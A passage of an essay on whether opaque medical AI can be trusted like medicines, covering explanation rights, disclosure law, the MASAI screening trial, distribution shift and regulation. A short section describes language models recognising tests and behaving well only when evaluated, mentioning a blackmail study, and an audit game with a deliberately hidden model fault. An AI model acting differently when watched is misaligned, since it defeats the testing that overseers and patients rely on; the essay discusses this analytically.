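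A bigger problem is that doctors would have to ignore the system whenever it was right for reasons they couldn't see. No specialist can confirm the retinal network's answer by looking at the photograph. Sometimes a further test can confirm an answer without anyone knowing how the system reached it. If a system flags a mole that looks harmless, a biopsy will usually show whether it is cancer. A prediction that a patient will have a stroke within ten years is much harder to check in time.

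The other exception is for patients so ill that they have little to lose. Ordinary diagnosis or treatment has presumably failed them, so the possible benefit of an opaque system outweighs the loss of explanation. Chan would require informed consent and safeguards like those for experimental treatments.

This exception makes the argument partly about weighing losses against gains. If a dying man may give up an explanation for a better chance of survival, a woman with a treatable cancer may want to give one up for a smaller gain. Chan himself describes a trade-off between care and the power of AI, so he and London disagree partly about how much accuracy an explanation is worth. And if the dying man can give informed consent, then a patient can give informed consent to a recommendation without knowing the grounds for it.

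### Is a diagnostic system more like a scanner or a colleague?

Doctors also rely on machines they don't fully understand. When discussing responsibility, Durán and Jongsma mention the MRI scanner, which uses magnets and radio waves to make images of the inside of the body. Most doctors couldn't fully explain how a scanner works, but they understand and control it well enough to be responsible for mistakes. Durán and Jongsma think the same can be true of medical AI.

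Chan answers in a footnote that a doctor who uses a scanner knows what evidence she is relying on. She can see the image of a tumour in the abdomen and decide how much weight to give it. She draws her own conclusion from that evidence, whereas a system that reports an 87% chance of cancer gives her the conclusion.

Another reason the scanner is a poor comparison is that physicists and engineers know how it turns radio signals from hydrogen atoms into a picture, even though many doctors don't. Some newer scanners use neural networks to clean up the images, which makes the comparison a little better.

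Early X-rays are a better test. Wilhelm Röntgen gave them that name in 1895 because he didn't know what they were, and physicists were still arguing about it more than fifteen years later. Doctors nevertheless began using them within weeks to find broken bones and bullets. They could trust the pictures because they could check them. If a surgeon cut where the picture showed a bullet, he found one. But the pictures didn't show that the rays were dangerous, and many doctors and patients suffered burns or cancer.

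So an instrument that is opaque to everyone can still be trustworthy if people can check what it shows. For example, some diagnostic systems outline a suspicious area on a breast scan, which the radiologist can then examine and may judge harmless. The retinal network, however, outputs only a number between 0 and 1.

Because it gives an answer, the retinal network is less like a medicine than like a colleague who considers the evidence and gives an opinion. But a doctor can ask her colleague whether he noticed an old scar or allowed for the patient's diabetes, and she can't ask the network anything. The colleague's reply may help her decide whether to trust him this time, even though people are sometimes wrong about their own reasons.

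Perhaps the closest comparison is with a laboratory test, which also gives a number without an explanation and which doctors learn to trust through studies. But a potassium test measures only potassium, so a doctor can combine the result with everything else she knows. If a system estimates a man's risk of a heart attack from his whole medical record, she has the problem Stier described of not knowing what the estimate already takes into account.

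### Reasons that a patient can weigh

A doctor who trusts a system's answer still has to help the patient decide what to do about it. Muralidharan and colleagues imagine Alice, who has advanced cancer and hopes to live until her granddaughter's birth in six months. Her doctor would have chosen chemotherapy, but he recommends palliative care, which aims to keep her comfortable, because an opaque system recommends it. On average the system gets better medical results than doctors, and its developers designed it to maximise quality-adjusted life-years.

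A quality-adjusted life-year is a year of life multiplied by a number for how good that year is, where 0 is equivalent to death and 1 is full health. Suppose Alice would live for four months at a quality of 0.75 with palliative care, or for seven months at 0.4 with chemotherapy:

palliative care = 4 × 0.75 = 3.0 quality-adjusted months

chemotherapy = 7 × 0.4 = 2.8 quality-adjusted months

Palliative care has the higher total, but only chemotherapy would let Alice meet her granddaughter. If she could see these figures, she might well choose chemotherapy. She gets only the recommendation, and there could be good reasons for it. Perhaps chemotherapy would make her much more ill than she expects, or would not keep her alive for six months.

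Muralidharan and colleagues argue that a treatment should fit the patient's values and that she should be able to understand why it does. It isn't enough for her doctor to be right. If he says, "Trust me, I've known you for thirty years", she may have good reason to believe him, but he has still made a decision that was hers to make. Véliz and colleagues similarly worry that a recommendation for chemotherapy may contain judgements about how much pain or a longer life matters, which neither the doctor nor the patient can see.

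Durán and Jongsma reply that this problem comes from offering patients too little choice, not from opacity. A system could rank several suitable treatments, and either it or the doctor could add the risks and side effects of each. The doctor would have to explain what the treatments involve, but not how the algorithm ranked them. This seems right about Alice. An opaque system could help her by predicting how long she would live and how ill she would feel on each treatment, but a fully readable system wouldn't help her if it showed her only which option had the higher total.

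Muralidharan and colleagues don't think tracing the algorithm is the solution either. In another of their examples, a system recommends palliative care to a man called Hal partly because he plays badminton, which happened to correlate with that recommendation in the training data. Knowing this doesn't help him choose, and may lead him to reject advice that suits him. They think he needs a sound argument for palliative care, whether or not the system used it. They propose a second program that would write such arguments for his doctor to check against the medical facts. One argument might be that chemotherapy causes nausea and mouth sores, and that few people would accept these for six more months of life, which Hal might agree with because he loves food.

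But if that argument is enough to persuade Hal by itself, he no longer needs the system's recommendation. If he is relying on the recommendation because the system is usually right, the badminton matters a great deal, since it suggests that an accident in the training data may have skewed its answer in his case. A fluent argument from another program could hide this. A true case explanation can help Hal decide whether to trust the system's answer, even if it doesn't help him decide what he wants from treatment.

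### Can a success rate be a reason?

Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, accept more of the comparison with lithium than Chan does. They say that if we care only about medical outcomes, the difficulty of explaining AI is no different from other gaps in medical knowledge. But they add that medicine also involves relations between people, and they draw on Kant's idea that respecting people means being able to justify how we treat them with reasons they should accept, or at least recognise as relevant. An opaque system's workings arguably can't provide such reasons, because nobody can follow or evaluate them.

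One reply is that a record of success is itself a reason to follow advice. Anyone can understand the statement "people like you who followed this advice lived longer". A patient can weigh it against the side effects, or object that the people in the study weren't much like her. A psychiatrist who recommends lithium relies on a similar statement.

Doctors can also look into an AI system's record on a patient's behalf. In *Medical Malpractice and Black-Box Medicine*, Price (2017) argues that doctors and hospitals are poorly placed to judge whether an opaque algorithm is accurate. But they can check the developer's expertise and whether independent researchers have validated the algorithm, and he thinks the law should require them to make these checks with care.

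A success rate is more useful as a reason when a patient is choosing for herself than when someone else is choosing between patients. Hospitals in many countries use MELD, a score based mainly on blood tests, to help decide who needs a liver transplant most urgently. A man low on the list can see which results put him there. If the laboratory mixed up his sample, he can ask for another test.

People can also challenge the formula itself. MELD uses a blood test for creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail but tends to be lower in women because they have less muscle. Women therefore got lower scores than men with equally bad kidneys, and in 2023 the United States adopted a version of MELD that gives women extra points.

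If an opaque system ranked the patients, the man could still check his blood results, and researchers could still discover that women were doing badly. But he couldn't see what had counted against him, so he wouldn't know what to dispute. The hospital could tell him only that the system's rankings are usually right, which is no more specific to him than the head count was to the man in seat 412. MELD is also based on statistics about other people, but it is a rule he can apply to himself and check.

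Lithium doesn't raise this problem, because a tablet plays no part in deciding who gets it. If a psychiatrist refuses to prescribe lithium, the patient can ask him why, and he can answer without knowing how lithium works.

### The right to an explanation in European law

European law gives people some rights to an explanation when a computer helps decide something important about them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 protects people, with some exceptions, from decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. When an organisation makes such decisions, Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the particular decision.

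An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that the customer had a right to know the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to the customer's data to get the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. If the agency thinks the information is a trade secret, it must give it to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

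An organisation can partly meet this standard without understanding its own system. For example, it could rerun the check with a higher income and report that another 200 euros a month would have changed the answer. It is less clear whether a post hoc explanation that only approximates the system would count as an account of what the organisation did.

These rights may not apply in hospitals, where doctors usually make the final decision. But in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court ruled that an automated credit score can itself count as a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A medical AI system's output might also count as a decision if a hospital's doctors almost always follow it.

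Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make with the help of AI. People can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of a decision if it seriously affects them in a way they think harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. But the article applies only to most of the high-risk uses listed in one annex to the Act, including hiring, credit scoring, eligibility for public healthcare and the triage of emergency patients. Software that diagnoses illness or recommends drugs usually falls under the rules for medical devices instead, so Nadia probably couldn't use Article 86 to find out why a system recommended a blood-pressure tablet.

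It is also uncertain when people can start using Article 86. Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed the main rules for this group of high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so formally it may already apply. But it depends on the rules that define high-risk systems, which also seem to be postponed, so in practice people may have to wait until December 2027.

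### Telling patients that AI was involved

American law deals with the subject mainly through informed consent, which requires doctors to tell patients what they need to know to accept or refuse treatment. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court held that doctors must disclose the risks a reasonable patient would consider important. A psychiatrist therefore has to warn Nadia that lithium can be poisonous, but he doesn't have to explain how it works, which nobody knows.

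Rodriguez (2026), in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, argues that a reasonable patient would also want to know if AI was used. The note begins with a patient whose trusted doctor says an MRI scan shows no tumour. Weeks later the patient discovers that an algorithm ruled out cancer. If the algorithm had been wrong, nobody could have explained why. Courts already think it matters to patients if another surgeon takes over an operation, a trainee takes part or a hospital has a scan read elsewhere, and Rodriguez thinks the same principle applies to AI.

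Under the proposed rule, doctors would have to tell patients when AI plays a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision and is more than a background tool. They would not have to explain how the system works, and patients would not get a right to veto its use or to insist on care from humans alone.

This would probably go further than the law does now. The law professor Sara Gerke told Medical Economics (2025) that doctors don't necessarily have to disclose their use of AI in most cases, with exceptions such as when a patient asks. The legal scholar Glenn Cohen, in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), suggests that the duty to disclose might extend to systems that are especially opaque or play an unusually large role in the decision.

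In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning systems to patients?*, Hatherley (2024) argues that doctors have no ethical duty to tell patients when they use AI to help make decisions. He says hospitals shouldn't use a system so unreliable that patients need a warning, or should give it only a very small role. A warning would shift responsibility for the system's failures away from the hospitals, regulators and developers who should have made it safe. He also thinks it is inconsistent to demand that doctors disclose the risk of bias in AI but not the risk from their own biases about race or sex.

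Other writers defend a duty to disclose by arguing that patients have a right to refuse AI if they have rational concerns about its effects on society, such as monopolies in diagnosis. Hatherley replies that this argument would let patients refuse any medical practice they had rational concerns about. Refusing is also sometimes impractical. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* gives the example of automated sepsis warnings built into hospital records, which neither patients nor doctors can usually opt out of. The article adds that telling patients about such a system doesn't lower the standard of accuracy it has to meet.

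Hatherley is right that a warning doesn't make a bad system acceptable, but that is a weaker objection to telling patients about good ones. Doctors warn patients about lithium even though it is worth taking for many of them, because people differ in the risks they will accept. Under Rodriguez's rule, the patient with the MRI scan would have learned about the algorithm at the first appointment and could have asked for a radiologist to read the scan too, though the doctor still couldn't have explained why the algorithm found no tumour.

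## Can an AI system be tested as a medicine is tested?

Researchers have tested some AI systems in trials much like those for drugs. These trials work best when a system does one narrow job, its weights stay fixed, and people can count the results. Many AI systems don't meet these conditions, and some of the difficulties also arise with medicines.

### A trial in breast screening

In Sweden's national screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (a breast X-ray). The MASAI trial tested whether AI could reduce this work without causing more cancers to be missed. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening or to screening with a commercial AI system. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of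 cancer, and one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, while two read those that scored 10.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers not found at screening but discovered before the next appointment or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio is 0.88, but values from 0.65 to 1.18 are reasonably compatible with the data. AI might therefore have reduced interval cancers by 35% or increased them by 18%, so AusDoc's headline is too strong. The researchers had set out to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they narrowly did.

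Screening with AI also caught a larger share of the cancers. Earlier results from the trial gave 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without it, and there were about 82 and 93 interval cancers. The share that screening found, called its sensitivity, was

with AI: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

without AI: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Most of this gain comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, some of which might never have troubled the women who had them. The lower number of large interval cancers in the AI group, 38 compared with 48, is more reassuring, though the trial wasn't designed to test that difference. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, and radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings.

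The trial didn't require anyone to explain why a particular mammogram scored 10. It measured what happened when radiologists used the system, which also matters because an accurate system may be useless in practice. It doesn't show whether fewer women will die of breast cancer, which would take much longer to find out.

Few AI systems have evidence this good. An analysis by MIT Critical Data, an international research consortium, found that most AI medical devices cleared for use had not been tested on patient outcomes, according to Clinical Research News' *Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices* (2026). Much of this evidence is missing because nobody required it. In the United States, a company can often get a device cleared by showing that it is about as safe and effective as one already on sale, sometimes with laboratory tests alone.

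### Will it work in the next hospital?

A trial of lithium in one city is useful to doctors in another because people's kidneys and brains work in much the same way. How well an AI system works also depends on a hospital's cameras, record-keeping and habits. Computer scientists call it distribution shift when people use a system on cases that differ from those developers trained or tested it on.

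*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable. One of them objects to the comparison with drugs because drug trials are supposed to predict results in ordinary practice, while an AI system's performance may fall sharply "even if it is used in another hospital in the same city". Its example is a system for detecting eye disease caused by diabetes, which outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many of the photographs taken at a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

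There was a worse problem with a model that hundreds of hospitals used to warn doctors about patients who might develop sepsis. Epic, the American patient-records software company that made it, had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 on the measure on which the retinal network scored 0.93. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and their colleagues at the University of Michigan checked the model on 38,455 hospital stays and got 0.63, where guessing would score 0.5. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, yet raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Different definitions of sepsis may explain part of the gap, but doctors at Michigan were getting much less help than Epic's figures suggested.

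Epic later revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. This is sensible, but it gives each hospital its own version, which nobody has tested anywhere else.

A system's overall accuracy can also fall when it is just as good at each type of case as before. Suppose it is right in 95% of common cases and 60% of rare ones. If rare cases make up a share r of the total, then

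overall accuracy = 0.95 × (1 − r) + 0.60 × r

At the hospital that tests the system, 5% of cases are rare:

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 93.25%

At a specialist centre, to which other hospitals send their most puzzling patients, 40% are rare:

0.95 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 81%

The error rate has almost tripled, from 6.75% to 19%. The specialist centre could have predicted this if the first hospital had published separate figures for common and rare cases. But researchers often publish only the overall figure. ICT&health's *Bias bij medische AI blijft vaak buiten beeld* describes a review of 545 studies that tested commercial AI products for radiology. Only 83 of the studies gave results for separate groups of patients, such as men and women, and the reviewers found just one study each for more than half of the 252 products.

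Separate figures wouldn't have revealed the problem in Thailand, because the lighting affected ordinary cases too. Only a test on that hospital's own photographs could have revealed it.

Drug trials have a similar weakness. Clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots, works only after a liver enzyme converts it into its active form. About 2% of white patients and 14% of Chinese patients can barely convert it, so a trial in one country may overstate how well the drug works in another. But because researchers know about the enzyme, doctors can test patients for this problem.

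Blackman and Veerapen reply that poor transfer is a fault of particular systems and their training data, and that a system with a sensible-looking explanation can also fail in a new place. They think doctors can guard against poor transfer by comparing a patient with the people in the data, as they would with the people in a drug trial. Such a comparison is reasonable for things like age and ethnicity, but less convincing for lighting or the make of a camera, since a doctor who doesn't know what a network relies on can't tell which differences matter. Testing the system again in each new hospital would be safer. It is expensive but requires no new kind of evidence.

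### Does the product stay the same?

Lithium carbonate is the same substance today as it was when researchers tested it. Lawrence Tallon, head of the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, says AI products are different. "As new data gets fed in, they learn, they adapt, they drift," he says in Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*.

Most medical AI products on the market are "locked" after approval and don't learn from new data, Farhad Abtahi, a researcher at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, told the Greek news site Newsbeast. The MASAI researchers, for example, used version 1.7.0 of a product called Transpara, according to *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026). A locked system can still become less accurate when hospitals buy new scanners or treat different patients.

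Antibiotics have the same problem. Resistance to penicillin spread among bacteria in the 1940s, though the drug itself hadn't changed. At one London hospital, the share of staphylococcus infections that resisted it rose from 14% in 1946 to 59% in 1948. The original trial results had been accurate for the bacteria of the time. Laboratories now test samples from patients to find out which antibiotics still work, and a hospital can similarly check a locked AI system against recent cases.

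Lee (2026) distinguishes AI systems that adjust their weights almost continuously from those that developers retrain and release at intervals. Requiring a new application for every retrained version would discourage companies from fixing known faults, so the FDA lets a company submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes future changes and how the company will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision.

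Manufacturers replace some of the strains in flu vaccines in most years, and regulators don't ask for a large new trial each time. This is a precedent for updating an AI system that has already been tested, but a vaccine manufacturer knows exactly which ingredient it has replaced. Retraining an AI system can alter every weight in its network, so a version that is better on average may be worse for some patients, and nobody can tell which ones by reading the weights.

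The rules for these plans don't specify which measurements should block an update. In *AEGIS* (2026), Afdideh, Astaraki, Abtahi and others at the Karolinska Institute propose a procedure for deciding this. They released the paper in March and published it in npj Digital Medicine in October.

Under AEGIS, developers set aside a fixed group of past patients and never train the system on them, so that they can compare versions fairly. Records of new patients arrive in batches. The developers use each batch to check the version already in use, then add it to the training data for the next one. In a demonstration with a model that detects sepsis, the main rules for a new version were roughly these:

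- Reject it if it catches less than 65% of the sepsis cases in the fixed group.
- Ask doctors to review it if it only just passes, or if it is clearly worse than the first version that was approved.
- Approve it with extra monitoring if 30% to 70% of the facts recorded about patients have shifted noticeably.
- Otherwise, approve it.

A separate alarm for the version already in use goes off if that version does badly on the new batch or if more than 90% of the recorded facts have shifted. This is useful because rejecting an update doesn't make the old version safe.

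Afdideh and colleagues tried the procedure on the records of 20,336 intensive-care patients. Over 11 simulated rounds, eight versions passed, one passed with extra monitoring and one went to doctors for review. The last version failed because it caught only 42.8% of cases. The alarm went off in the same round, so the hospital would have had no version it could safely use.

The demonstration shows that a computer can apply such rules, but not that they protect patients. The researchers chose the limits only as illustrations, and their model used data from each patient's whole stay, so it wasn't giving an early warning. The limits also leave a gap, since a shift in 80% of the recorded facts counts as neither minor nor major. The longer developers keep the fixed group, the less it may resemble the hospital's current patients.

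Some monitoring of this sort is necessary, though, because the usual reports of harm miss gradual decline. Afdideh and colleagues cite Boris Babic and others, who studied 943 reports to the FDA about AI devices and point out that a slow loss of accuracy doesn't count as an adverse event. Agência Brasil's *Reino Unido vai monitorar dispositivos médicos baseados em IA* (2026) reports that on 6 October Tallon said medical AI in the UK would need constant monitoring after approval, and that the government would accept all 44 recommendations from an official commission. The law firm Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that this doesn't change the law immediately.

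### What is the system for?

Regulators approve a drug for an indication, meaning a particular illness in particular patients. The indication determines whom researchers should recruit and what they should measure. The system in the MASAI trial had a similarly clear purpose. A general-purpose language model, however, might draft a letter, check a contract or suggest a diagnosis, and its makers can't list everything people will ask it to do.

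Doctors also prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, which is called off-label prescribing. In 2006 Randall Stafford and his colleagues estimated that 21% of American prescriptions for common drugs were off-label, and that about three-quarters of those had little or no scientific support. So medicine is less orderly than the comparison suggests. But a doctor who prescribes off-label usually knows the drug's normal dose and common side effects from its approved use. Someone who uses a chatbot for a new purpose has less information to rely on, since a model that writes good letters may still get a drug's dose wrong.

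Researchers can run a trial of an AI system for one use at a time. In 2025 Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and their colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what they should do. Some people had help from a language model, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People using the same models named one less than 35% of the time, no better than the control group. They often left out important details or didn't recognise the right suggestion when the model made it.

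The models in that trial are now out of date, and newer ones may be better at drawing out the details. But most tests of language models are done without people, and the researchers would have missed the problem if they had tested that way.

Testing every use this way would take a huge number of cases. By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 cases without a serious error to show that such errors happen less than once in 1,000 cases. For a model with 1,000 different uses, that comes to three million cases, and developers may have to repeat them all for a new version. They could concentrate on the most dangerous uses, but they would have to identify those first.

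### Can anyone tell whether the advice worked?

Meyer's *That Unsettling Feeling When AI Works but We Don't Understand Why* discusses an essay by Mikael Huuhtanen about knowledge that people can use but not understand. Meyer explains that if an AI system offers a treatment that reliably cures an illness, it is easy to accept because its effect on the patient's body tests it. But if the system gives advice on how to organise a society, people may only be able to check it by following it and living with the consequences.

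This contrast is useful, but it makes medicine look easier than it is. An anaesthetic shows its effect at once, but in CAST the heart drugs visibly suppressed patients' extra beats while making those patients more likely to die. Doctors also give advice, and it can fail without anyone noticing. From the 1950s many told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, partly to stop them choking. This made cot death more likely, but cot death is so rare that hardly any family could have discovered the connection. In 2005 Ruth Gilbert and her colleagues estimated that a systematic review of the evidence in 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in the UK.

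Researchers eventually found the danger by comparing large numbers of babies, and they can sometimes test a government policy in a similar way. In 1997 Mexico began paying poor families whose children went to school. To test the policy, the government took 506 villages that weren't yet in the programme and chose 320 of them at random to join in 1998. School enrolment rose more in those villages than in the others. If an opaque AI system had suggested the payments, the result would have been just as convincing.

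But a country can't try a new constitution in half its villages. It would have to adopt the constitution and wait, perhaps for decades, while many other things changed. People would also disagree about what counts as success, since some care most about prosperity and others about freedom or equality. If an AI system recommended the constitution, a good record on smaller questions would support the recommendation to some extent, but people would mainly need arguments they could examine for themselves.

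### What if the system recognises the test?

Some language models can recognise that they are being tested, which a medicine cannot do. The Claude model that refrained from blackmail in Anthropic's 2026 study is one example. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) mention the related worry that training might encourage advanced models to behave well in tests but not in actual use.

The nearest parallel in medicine to a model that recognises a test comes from patients rather than drugs. Some people's blood pressure rises when a doctor measures it, so doctors ask them to wear a monitor for a day of normal activity. Developers can similarly study what a model does in ordinary use, or look at its internal activity during a test, as Anthropic did. Running more tests of the same kind may not help, because a model that recognises one staged situation may recognise the others too. There is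 no sign of this problem in a system that only scores mammograms.

### Should governments approve AI as they approve drugs?

Scherer (2017), in *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks*, argued that people can accept drugs nobody fully understands because companies have to test them thoroughly first. He argued that companies should have to test opaque AI rigorously too, but he thought an agency like the FDA would be neither practical nor effective for such a complex technology.

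Others have called for such an agency, including the psychologist Gary Marcus, who proposed one to the US Congress in 2023. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) emphasises incentives. A drug company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so it has a strong reason to obey the rules and produce good evidence. By contrast, a large technology company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business.

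Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine whether this model would suit frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose systems. Under approval regulation, as they define it, a regulator makes a company test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. The FDA can insist on well-run trials because companies need its permission. Carpenter and Ezell think several conditions that make this work for drugs may be missing for frontier AI.

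A medicine is a clearly defined product. The FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. But developers and their customers can modify an AI model by training it further or connecting it to other software, and either may change its risks. That makes it hard to say when a modified model needs new approval, or whether a report of harm from one version applies to the others.

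Regulators also need to know what harms to look for. They have decades of experience detecting liver damage from drugs and estimating its probability. Nobody has a comparable list of harms for frontier AI. Developers often hire people to try to provoke harmful behaviour, but these testers mostly look for dangers that someone has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the period before the 2008 crisis, when financial institutions' stress tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

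The timing of approval is another difficulty. A drug that fails its trials usually sits harmlessly on a shelf. An unreleased AI model may be dangerous if someone steals its weights, so a regulator might have to approve a model before a company trains it. The regulator would then have no model to test and would have to judge the company's plans and security instead.

Finally, a regulator has to know what companies are doing. Drug trials are hard to hide because they involve hospitals and outside scientists, but an AI company can do much of its testing in private. Even the FDA struggles to make companies finish the follow-up studies they promise. For drugs approved in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of 85 such studies five years later, according to a study cited by Carpenter and Ezell. AI may be easier to monitor in one respect, because training the largest models takes enormous amounts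 of computing power, which the owners of data centres could report.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of drug-style approval for frontier AI. They think governments could learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests, and that the industry may change in ways that make approval more workable. Their objections are much weaker against narrow medical systems. The breast-screening system has a known maker, a version number and one task, and researchers can count the cancers it misses. The UK commission has proposed what Eastern Eye calls an "L plate" scheme, named after the sign on a learner driver's car, in which health workers would try new AI models under close supervision before wider use.

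The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes drug-style approval of AI because it expects politicians to use it against companies they dislike. In July 2026 it argued that the United States now had a worse system. By its account, the White House set up a supposedly voluntary system for evaluating frontier models, then used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic had to shut them down. Cato complains that the government never published a standard for when a model is safe enough to release, whereas the FDA at least has to base its decisions on technical evidence about specific risks.

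## Is the ignorance temporary, and what does it cost while it lasts?

Doctors used aspirin for about seventy years before biochemists explained how it works, and a hospital that uses a well-tested but opaque AI system might hope that someone will eventually explain that too. Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that AI companies don't understand their own creations. He called this ignorance "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

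That claim is too strong if taken literally. Bakers and brewers used yeast for thousands of years before Louis Pasteur showed that living cells cause fermentation, and breeders turned wolves into sheepdogs without knowing about genes. Amodei partly concedes the point in a footnote listing things that people understand in principle but not in detail, such as snowflakes, brain development and economies, the last of which are human creations. He also quotes his colleague Chris Olah's saying that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg makes a similar comparison with a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed around with no idea how it works.

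The claim is more accurate when limited to computers. For most of the history of computing, someone had to work out how to do a job before a computer could do it. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes a New York Times Magazine article by Oliver Whang about Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue looked up to 12 moves ahead and scored billions of positions by rules its designers had written, so they knew how it chose a move.

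### A known tablet in an unknown body

The word "creations" also marks a difference from medicines, because with the retinal network, nobody can explain the manufactured thing itself. Chemists at a factory that makes lithium carbonate can write down its formula, Li₂CO₃, and measure the impurities in the tablets. But the part nobody can explain happens in the patient's body, which the factory didn't make.

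Medicine has had products like that too. In 1796 Edward Jenner began protecting people from smallpox with material from cowpox sores, and doctors spread his vaccine around the world long before anyone knew what a virus was. In 1939 Allan Downie found that the virus in the vaccine was different from the cowpox virus that infects cows. Scientists still aren't sure where the vaccine virus came from, but the vaccine wiped out smallpox.

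The retinal network is hard to explain partly because anatomists don't know what distinguishes a man's retina from a woman's. If they discovered that, they would be much closer to explaining the network.

Still, AI developers can choose a different design for their systems, an option psychiatrists don't have with the brain. In Chicago Booth's *Can We Break Open AI’s Black Box?*, the statistician Bryon Aragam says that developers can make a network as big and deep as they like and still have "interpretability baked in from the beginning". If he is right, some of the ignorance about AI is avoidable. But nobody has yet shown this for a leading language model, and the interpretable models that OpenAI built are far smaller.

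### Is a network easier to study than a body?

In 1986 biologists published a map of the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a worm with only 302 nerve cells. Forty years later they still can't fully explain its behaviour. One reason is that the map shows which cells connect but not how strongly each connection acts. In an artificial neural network, the weights specify how strong each connection is, and researchers can change any of them and see what happens. Amodei urges neuroscientists to work on AI partly because data from artificial networks are much easier to collect.

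Amodei briefly describes an experiment at Anthropic which suggests that access to a model's weights and training data helps researchers find its faults. One group deliberately trained a model to have a hidden fault, and four other teams tried to find it. Three succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The team that failed was the only one without that access. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the experiment doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

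AI is also harder to study because it changes quickly. The enzyme that aspirin disables is the same today as it was in 1971, so John Vane's discovery is still useful. AI companies replace their models every few months, so someone who spends two years explaining one may finish after people have stopped using it. Amodei says Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more. The researchers had therefore probably found at most about 3% of Sonnet's features. Some discoveries carry over from one model to the next, but researchers will need many more like these to keep up.

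In 2025 Amodei bet strongly that within five to ten years researchers would be able to reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models. He also worried that such models might arrive before researchers could do this. People could then understand every old model but not the ones they use.

### What no person could ever follow

Some ignorance may be permanent. In 2009 the philosopher Paul Humphreys defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its result. It is *essentially* opaque to her if she could never know all of this, given the kind of being she is. A weather simulation with trillions of steps is essentially opaque to humans, who don't live long enough to check every step, but it might not be to a being that could check a trillion steps a second.

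By this definition, the step-by-step working of a large neural network is essentially opaque to us. Ratti and Zuchowski claim that a drug's mechanism is also essentially opaque, "at least in practice", because it can have millions of interacting parts.

This argument relies too much on the number of parts. People can understand a process with any number of parts if a short, true description covers what matters. Nobody could follow the roughly hundred billion trillion molecules in a party balloon, but a physicist can easily explain that the balloon shrinks in a freezer because colder molecules move more slowly and push less hard on the rubber. Similarly, aspirin disables a vast number of enzyme molecules, all in the same way.

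"In practice" also fits badly with "essentially", which Humphreys used for what people could never know, not for what they would find difficult. It would be safer to say that nobody yet knows whether there is a short explanation for lithium's effect on mood, or for most of what a large network does. Researchers have found short descriptions for a few things that Claude does, such as adding 36 and 59, but those may be the easy cases.

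The physicist Mario Krenn, who works on AI at the University of Tübingen, expects computers will soon produce physics solutions that physicists can't understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). But he thinks other tools, perhaps AI tools, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. Different people could then understand different pieces, even if nobody understood the whole.

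### Intellectual debt

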